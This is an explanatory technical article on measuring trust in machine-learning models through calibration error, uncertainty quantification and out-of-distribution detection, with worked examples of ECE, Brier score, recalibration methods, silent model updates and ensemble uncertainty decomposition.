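# Calibration error, uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection as measures of trust in AI systems that are updated

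## What do calibration, uncertainty and out-of-distribution measures each ask about a model?

People use calibration error, uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection to decide when they can rely on a machine-learning model's output. Accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right, is too coarse for that decision because it is an average. If a program reads 95% of medical scans correctly, a doctor can't tell from that figure which scans it misread.

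Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Uncertainty quantification measures how unsure the model is about a particular output. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that seem not to come from the kind of data the model was built for. The three are easy to confuse, partly because engineers often use the same number for all of them, the probability the model gives its top answer.

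### From an input to a confidence

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

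A language model does the same thing repeatedly, with the tokens in its vocabulary (words and word fragments) as the classes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network produces one logit per token, softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them. The system then appends that token to the text and starts again.

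Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that a system assigns to an output as the chance that it is right. For a classifier, it is usually the largest softmax probability. For a language model, it can be measured in more than one way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 just after "Answer:". In a separate pass, they asked each model to rate its own answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Token probabilities are harder to interpret for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same answer. They are also often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

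### Three questions about one output

A model is calibrated if, among all outputs with confidence p, a share p is right, for every value of p. For example, if a diagnostic system predicts a 70% chance of disease, about 70% of the patients who get that prediction should have the disease (Wang, 2023, *Calibration in Deep Learning*). A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. Wang shows two classifiers with accuracies of 83.8% and 83.4%, and the less accurate one is better calibrated. Calibration is a property of a model on a whole dataset, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, so nobody can check it on a single patient, who either has the disease or doesn't. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

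Uncertainty, by contrast, is measured for each individual output. One common measure is entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99/1 split about 0.08 bits. Some of this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the data and more training data would not remove it. The rest is epistemic and comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a training set of a hundred dogs and one cat, where adding cats would reduce it.

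Whether an input belongs to the training distribution is separate from both the model's uncertainty and its calibration. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs outputs 50/50 on blurry photographs that could be either, and is right on half of them, it is highly uncertain and perfectly calibrated on the kind of input it was built for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the features separating cats from dogs may also be present in a photograph of an airplane. If the logits for the airplane are 6 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.993, so the measured uncertainty is tiny even though the answer is nonsense. A calibration test on cats and dogs would never reveal this, because it contains no airplanes.

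Li and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion. They tested how well uncertainty scores separate two groups of images: those from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for which human annotators had found more than one valid label, and those of classes the models had never seen. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6, so they barely distinguished ambiguous images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones.

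Out-of-distribution detection works much better on easier tests. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97. Still, some malformed digits got high entropy and some clothes got very low entropy.

A model can answer correctly even when an input is unfamiliar. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared a network's confidence with scores based on its internal features. The feature-based scores were better at spotting unfamiliar medical images but worse at predicting which answers were wrong. A hospital that wants to catch both errors and unfamiliar scans should therefore not assume that one detector will be enough.

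### Calibration and ranking

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show why a low ECE is not enough.

The model lacks ranking, also called discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC can also measure this, by comparing right answers with wrong ones. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, so the model that always gives 0.8 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model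 can also rank answers perfectly but give misleading confidences. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, even though every answer with a confidence of 0.98 is wrong.

This happens with real systems. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a signal read from inside the network. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which were not statistically distinguishable. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the high- and low-confidence groups. The pooled comparison used different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

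Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using held-out labelled data, mostly corrects the confidence values without changing their ranking. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues say this of temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number T. That is correct with two classes but, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, only roughly correct with more. For example, a ten-class model might give image A a top logit that leads one rival by 1.5 and the others by far more, and image B a top logit that leads all nine rivals by 4. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.82 for A and 0.86 for B. At T = 2 they are 0.68 and 0.45, so the order reverses. In practice, such reversals do little to improve the ranking.

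### Answering only some of the cases

Confidence scores are mainly used for selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and hands all other cases to a person or another system. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate among the answers given, but the system then answers fewer cases.

To show how much accuracy a model could gain by answering fewer cases, Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a model is right on 80% of cases, ideal ranking would let it answer 80% of them without a mistake. If it had to answer 90%, its best possible accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. A model with the same confidence in every case can only pick which ones to answer at random, so its accuracy stays at 80% however few it answers.

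They then tested what narrows the gap to the ideal, using three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed it the most, because averaging reorders the cases.

Ranking determines how good the available trade-offs are, but calibration still matters because it lets someone choose among them sensibly. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a referral to a doctor, the system should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%, which means a confidence above 0.8. This works only if answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time. If the score ranks well but isn't calibrated, somebody has to find the right threshold by testing it on labelled cases.

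### When the inputs or the model change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or calibrated on and the data it now receives. Here x is the input and y is the correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) formally defines the first three kinds of shift below, and Li and colleagues describe the last.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
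|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y given x) | A sentiment classifier moves to a platform where people write different posts |
| Label-frequency (prior probability) shift | p(y), how common each label is | p(x given y) | A disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same |
| Changed input–label relation (concept shift) | p(y given x) | p(x) | The same salary stops counting as "high" |
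| New classes (semantic shift) | The set of possible labels | Nothing in particular | A cat-and-dog classifier meets an airplane |

A shift in label frequency can make a model miscalibrated even when each input looks familiar and the model's uncertainty stays low. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a symptom occurs in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A patient with the symptom then has a 90% chance of being ill, and a well-calibrated model outputs 0.9. If only one patient in ten is later ill, the chance given the symptom drops to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, but the unchanged model still outputs 0.9.

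The model can change as well. Developers may retrain it on newer data, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job. Language models go through further training after the first stage, for instance to make them follow instructions. Developers may also compress a model so that it needs fewer resources to run, by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), deleting some of them (pruning), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). The provider may also replace the model with a new release.

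Customers who reach a model through an API, an interface to a system on the provider's machines, may not notice any of this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the model name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers it examined published a central list of the fixed version each such name currently points to. The paper also counts changes around the model, such as new system instructions, safety filters or rules for routing requests, which can alter the output without changing the weights.

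Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes directly. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed any of them, and the test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The distinction hardly matters to a customer who applies a threshold to those probabilities, since either kind of change can shift them.

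A calibration result, an AUROC or a threshold applies to one model, one way of computing the score and one source of inputs, and needs to be measured again when any of these changes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) illustrates this with a small experiment. On 100 clear photographs of food, Qwen2-VL's average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92, while the confidence it stated in words scored 0.49. Average token probability in another model, SmolVLM, scored 0.77. On very dark versions of the photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, and the AUROC of its token probability fell to 0.62, which is compatible with guessing. Qwen2-VL's AUROCs on the clear photographs are fragile because it made only one mistake on them, compared with nearly eighty on the dark ones. In a separate run, temperature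 scaling fitted on clear pictures cut the ECE on them from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

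## How is calibration error computed, and how far can the number be trusted?

A model's true calibration error is the average distance between its confidence and the chance that an answer with that confidence is right. Writing c for the confidence and E for the average over all cases the model could meet,

true calibration error = E | P(right given c) − c |

Nobody can observe P(right given c) directly. A test set is finite, and a neural network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so there is usually one case at each value of c. The common workaround is to sort the test cases into bins of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

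ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of test cases, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that the model gets right, and confₘ its average confidence on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width, and most later work copied that choice.

### A reliability table worked by hand

Suppose a classifier with two classes answers 100 test cases, and its confidence happens to take only four values.

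| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.090, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average. A reliability diagram plots the same table with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error as the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

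ECE does not reflect the direction of each gap, although overconfidence and underconfidence are very different faults for someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. This classifier is overconfident in the top three rows, which contribute 0.085, and underconfident in the last, which contributes 0.005.

### Top-label, classwise and full calibration

The formula above uses only the probability of the model's top answer, so it measures top-label calibration. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group probabilities of 0.6 for flu, 0.3 for a cold and 0.1 for pneumonia. If 60% of them have flu and 40% have pneumonia, the model's top-label calibration is perfect, but pneumonia is four times as common as it predicted.

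Classwise calibration is stricter. It requires that, for each class, a fraction p of the cases given probability p for that class belong to it. The pneumonia model does not meet this requirement.

Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the true frequencies among cases that receive that list. A model can pass every classwise check without being fully calibrated. For example, a model might predict probabilities for four diagnoses, giving half of the patients (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0) and the other half (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4), when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) in the first half and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4) in the second. The first diagnosis gets 0.3 everywhere and occurs in 30% of all patients, so its classwise error is zero. The other three also have zero classwise error. But a doctor who reads the first list would think the first diagnosis has a probability of 0.3 when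 it is actually 0.6.

Full calibration is also the hardest to measure, because the number of bins needed to cover all possible lists of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes. Most published figures are therefore for top-label calibration.

### Zero error from a useless forecaster, and positive error from a perfect one

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, has a calibration error of zero, like the model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.8. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, points out that the easiest way to "recalibrate" any classifier is therefore to discard its outputs and always predict the frequencies in the held-out data. In the table above, replacing every confidence with 0.77 would cut ECE from 0.090 to zero.

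Sampling noise causes the opposite failure, giving even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.9 is tested on 1,000 cases, divided equally among 15 bins. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so the bin's measured accuracy varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/67), or 0.037. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives an ECE of about 0.03. With 10,000 cases it would be about 0.009.

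This problem is severe with small test sets. On 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated model with the confidences in the table would have an ECE of about 0.05, more than half of the table's 0.090.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022, first circulated in 2020). They generated outputs from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences imitated those of an image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 cases each, and consistently got a large ECE. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because noise can only widen the measured gap in a bin whose real gap is zero, whereas it is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it.

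### What the bins do to the estimate

Bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose half the cases in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 0.10.

Wide bins push the estimate down and small samples push it up. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, conclude that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average. They also show that if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the error from binning is at most proportional to 1/B and the error from sampling is at most proportional to √(B/n), where B is the number of bins and n is the number of labelled cases. The bound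 on the total error is tightest when B grows as the cube root of n, and it then shrinks as one over the cube root of n. Halving that bound therefore takes eight times as many labelled cases.

The type of bin matters as well. Neural networks often give most cases a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and leave a handful of noisy cases in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases had lower bias. They recommend two refinements:

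- A debiased estimator approximates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. It did better on perfectly calibrated models.
- Their own "sweep" estimator uses as many equal-sized bins as it can before accuracy stops rising with confidence from bin to bin. It did better on miscalibrated models.

These details can change which recalibration method is chosen. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods, then compared the choice with the one implied by smooth curves fitted to the data. The choices matched for three of the ten networks with standard ECE and for seven with the sweep estimator.

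### Why no estimator works without assumptions

Better bins can't remove the problem entirely. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a theorem that no estimator of calibration error is reliable for every distribution of data, however large the sample.

Two imaginary models show why. Both output confidences spread finely around 0.5. For the first, every case is a fair coin flip, so the model is perfectly calibrated. For the second, the exact confidence completely determines the outcome. A prediction at 0.50013 is always right, one at 0.50014 is always wrong, and so on in an irregular pattern. The second model's confidence is off by 0.5 everywhere, so its squared calibration error is 0.25. But a sample contains each exact confidence only once, so samples from both models look like the same irregular mix of right and wrong answers. An estimator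 that gives the same average result for both must be off by at least 0.125 for one of them, which is the figure in the theorem.

Real models are unlikely to behave like the second one. Any usable estimate depends on assuming that cases with similar confidence have a similar chance of being right. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

ECE can also jump when predictions barely change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two possible inputs, equally common, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that gives both a 0.5 probability of label 1 has a true calibration error of zero. If it gives 0.49 to the first and 0.51 to the second, its error rises to 0.49, even though its predictions are now slightly more informative.

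### The Brier score and log loss

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by stating its true probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when q = p. The other common rule, log loss, is the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened). It punishes confident mistakes much more heavily: using natural logarithms, a wrong answer costs 4.6 at confidence 0.99, 9.2 at 0.9999 and an infinite amount at 1. Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main measure in CalArena because a single such case can make log loss infinite.

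The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the table above,

Σ share × gap² + Σ share × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) = 0.0105 + 0.159 = 0.1695

The refinement part is the uncertainty that would remain if every confidence were corrected to the accuracy of its group. It falls when a model separates easy cases from hard ones. A base-rate forecaster that always states 0.77 has a calibration part of zero, but its refinement part is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177, so its Brier score is worse than the model's. The model's refinement part is 0.159, and the difference between the two refinement parts is the model's resolution. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), a study of language models' factual knowledge, reports the Brier score alongside a calibration error to penalise uninformative confidence.

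The total Brier score alone is a poor measure of calibration. In this example, the refinement part makes up 94% of the score. Refinement depends on how hard the test cases are as well as on the model, so a low Brier score can come from easy test cases.

### Recalibration

Guo and colleagues made recalibration a standard step for neural networks by showing that some were badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, nearly all of it overconfidence. They attribute this to training that minimises log loss, because once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse.

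In temperature scaling, engineers choose the divisor T that minimises log loss on held-out labelled cases. A T above 1 moves every confidence towards an even split. For the table above, the best T is about 1.5, which changes the four confidences from 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.88, 0.76, 0.67 and 0.53. ECE falls from 0.090 to about 0.046. The last group gets worse because its confidence was already below its accuracy of 0.60, and a single T can't raise some confidences while lowering others.

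Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b. For a yes/no classifier with logit z, the new probability of "yes" is σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor a works like 1/T, and b shifts every prediction towards "yes" or "no". Platt scaling can therefore correct a classifier that is biased towards one class, which temperature scaling can't do because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

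Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The procedure goes through the cases in order of confidence. Wherever a group is less accurate than the one below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy. If 7 of 10 cases at confidence 0.55 were right but only 12 of 20 at 0.75, both groups would get 19/30, or 0.63. The method can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data and gives identical confidences to cases that the model had ranked differently.

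Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes by fitting a full matrix of weights, raised the ECE to 0.255 because it fitted about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections work best.

CalArena qualifies that conclusion. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, and measured each method by how much it lowered the Brier score. No function applied to a model's output can improve the refinement part of that score, so any reduction after recalibration must come from better calibration. A method that blurs the model's distinctions makes refinement worse, which raises the score. Structured matrix scaling, the best method on average for several classes, has as many parameters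 as ordinary matrix scaling but adds penalties suited to the number of classes and cases. The problem in 2017 was therefore overfitting, which careful penalties can control.

Smooth corrections also did better than those that sort cases into bins. Binning methods ranked well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration, so a team choosing by ECE could easily pick a harmful method. Recalibration helped image classifiers a lot, but for older yes/no models on tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the model alone. The comparison did not include language models. All of these corrections assume that the held-out cases resemble those the model will be used on, and can fail when the inputs shift.

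### Measuring calibration without bins

One way to avoid the jumps in ECE is to measure how far a model's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposed this distance as the standard against which to judge other measures. In the example with two inputs, the model that outputs 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.01 away from the perfectly calibrated model that always outputs 0.5, so its distance is at most 0.01, while its ECE is 0.49. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the guarantee that if a model's predictions move by ε on average, the distance changes by at most ε.

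Błasiok and colleagues also identified three measures that can be computed efficiently from data and stay within fixed bounds of this distance. One of them, smooth calibration error, measures how strongly any gently varying function of the confidence correlates with the model's errors. If no such function correlates with them, the model is close to calibrated.

Smoothing can also remove the jumps in ECE itself. Smooth ECE replaces bins with weighted averages over cases of similar confidence. Chidambaram and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the logits, which makes the error change continuously with the predictions. To check whether the jumps matter in practice, they compared this logit-smoothed ECE with ordinary binned ECE for a range of networks on standard image datasets, and the two were almost identical. The discontinuity therefore seems to be a minor problem for models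 like these, although sampling noise in small test sets is still a serious one.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error from how much recalibration would improve a model's score. If the best possible correction would lower the model's Brier score by 0.0105, as in the table, then its squared calibration error is 0.0105. The estimator fits a correction on part of the test data, measures the improvement on the rest, and rotates the parts until every case has been held out. The paper's contribution is a scoring rule that makes this work for the absolute gap used in ECE.

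With two classes, the fitted correction indicates whether the confidence c of each held-out case should go up or down. The case contributes y − c if up and c − y if down, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 20 cases at confidence 0.85 in the table, a good correction points down. The 14 right answers then contribute −0.15 each and the 6 wrong ones 0.85 each. These average to 0.15, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. A correction that points the wrong way lowers the estimate, so apart from sampling noise V-ECE can only underestimate the calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model the contributions average zero, whereas binned ECE would be positive.

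Berta and colleagues tested estimators on data where the true calibration error was known. They took the outputs of 344 real classifiers of tabular data, fitted a model of how often each output was right, and drew new labels from that model. V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for problems with several classes. With two classes, its default version was close to the best at estimating the absolute calibration error, and statistically tied with plain ECE using equal-sized bins. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. V-ECE tends to underestimate the error instead. With two classes, its estimate was typically 84% of the true absolute calibration error but only 37% of the squared one, so a low value is weaker evidence of good calibration than a high value is of bad calibration.

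Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE needs no fitted correction and no settings. It sorts the cases by confidence, multiplies each case's error y − c by that of its neighbour, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If a model's confidence is 0.9 but it is right 70% of the time, the errors average −0.2 and their products average 0.04, the square of the gap. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n as long as the calibration curve doesn't fluctuate wildly. The basic version assumes that no two cases have the same confidence, but an extension handles ties, which matter for language models that repeatedly give the same confidence, such as 90%.

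Chatterjee and Barber also derive a test of perfect calibration that is valid at any sample size. For 1,000 cases with confidence near 0.9, it rejects at the 5% level when rankECE exceeds about 0.013, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.12. This threshold is cautious, and their large-sample test requires less evidence to reject, but 1,000 cases can still establish little about small errors.

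### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

People often use ECE or the Brier score to decide which of two models is better calibrated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in accuracy confound this comparison. If two language models give every answer a confidence of 1.0, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4. The first looks much better calibrated, although both assign confidence in the same way. Across 40 comparisons between models, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

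Their method, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), compares two models in three ways. (The abbreviation also stands for adaptive calibration error, an ECE with equal-sized bins, which is what it means in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*.)

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Half of the comparisons retained at least 78% of the questions.
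- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but gives the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of the answers that each of them gave.

Yang and colleagues compared small with large models, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning, on five sets of questions. Controlling for accuracy reversed the ranking in up to 53% of the size comparisons and up to 65% of the reasoning comparisons, depending on the setting. Across 120 comparisons by ECE, only 28% of the original rankings stayed the same under all three controls. They studied only models with public weights, and did not test whether the controlled rankings predict which model is safer to use with a confidence threshold.

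There is good reason to doubt that the controlled figures measure calibration in the ordinary sense. Suppose model A always outputs a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B always outputs 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment reweights A's answers until its accuracy is 60% but leaves its confidence at 0.9, so A now has an ECE of 0.3 and appears worse calibrated than B. Instance alignment has a similar problem because it selects cases by whether the answers were right, and that information isn't available when a model outputs its confidence.

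The raw and controlled figures therefore serve different purposes. A hospital that will take a model's confidence at face value needs the raw calibration error on cases like its own, since that is the error it will experience. A developer who wants to know whether a new version assigns confidence differently, or merely gets more answers right, has to account for accuracy. Making an overconfident model more accurate will lower its ECE even if the model's stated confidence in every answer stays the same.

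## How do ensembles, Bayesian methods and conformal prediction express uncertainty?

One set of softmax probabilities can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 for "cat" may come from a blurry photograph or from a lack of similar training examples. One way to tell the two apart is to compare the predictions of several models that fit the training data about equally well. If every model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, the photograph is probably ambiguous. If half the models give "cat" a probability near 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability near 1, the training data didn't determine the label.

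### Several predictions for one input

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to express uncertainty. Engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights, run every copy on the input and average the probabilities. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

Dropout at test time (Monte Carlo dropout) needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different prediction.

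Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. The training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Writing θ for all the weights together, the prediction is an average over the posterior:

p(y given x, data) = ∫ p(y given x, θ) p(θ given data) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution and draw samples from it. The Bayesian networks in the *probly* (2026) benchmark use a bell curve for each weight in their main layers. Training fits the mean and width of each curve, and every prediction averages over 100 sampled sets of weights.

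These methods can give different uncertainty estimates for the same prediction. *Toward Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty of Neural Network-Based …* (2026), a study of neural networks that model turbulence, found that deep ensembles predicted most accurately but were overconfident in some regions, while dropout was underconfident.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose N members give the probabilities p₁ to p_N for one input, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

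H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the members, serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, the mutual information, serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member made the prediction, so it is zero when all members agree.

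Here are two ensembles of two members each, with entropy in bits:

| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Someone who saw only the averages could not tell the two photographs apart. In the second row, each member has an entropy of 0.29, and the other 0.71 comes from disagreement between members. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning, where engineers choose which cases to label next. A person can't label the blurry photograph any better than the model can, so it is more useful to label the one on which the members disagree.

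### Does the split measure what it is supposed to?

The arithmetic is exact, but researchers dispute whether the two terms measure what they are named for. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises objections that Wimmer and colleagues raised in 2023. One is that mutual information isn't largest under complete ignorance. If the members of a very large ensemble give probabilities of "cat" spread evenly from 0 to 1, a natural way to represent knowing nothing, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1, it is 1 bit.

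Another objection is that mutual information gives equal disagreements different scores. It is 0.007 bits for members at 0.45 and 0.55, but 0.037 bits for members at 0.01 and 0.11, which are just as far apart. Splitting the variance instead of the entropy removes this problem, because the epistemic part is then the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.0025 in both cases. The first objection remains, because the evenly spread ensemble still scores lower than the one divided between 0 and 1.

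Small ensembles also limit how uncertainty can be divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose nine of ten members give "cat" a probability of 1 and the tenth gives it 0.9. The average entropy (the aleatoric part) is 0.047 bits and the mutual information (the epistemic part) is 0.034 bits, so the aleatoric part is larger even though nine members are fully certain. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that when the members are nearly certain and nearly agree, no set of N predictions can make the epistemic part larger. More generally, an ensemble of N members cannot produce some combinations of the two quantities. All of these combinations have an aleatoric part below 1/N bits, so adding members shrinks the affected region. The exact boundary of this region is proved for two classes, but for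 more classes it rests on a conjecture supported by simulations.

Large networks tend to be very confident, so many of their predictions fall in that region. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights and held out three classes as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric part often detected the unfamiliar classes better. Detection still improved with size. A low epistemic score in a large network is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned its subject well, but the score may still be useful for ranking inputs.

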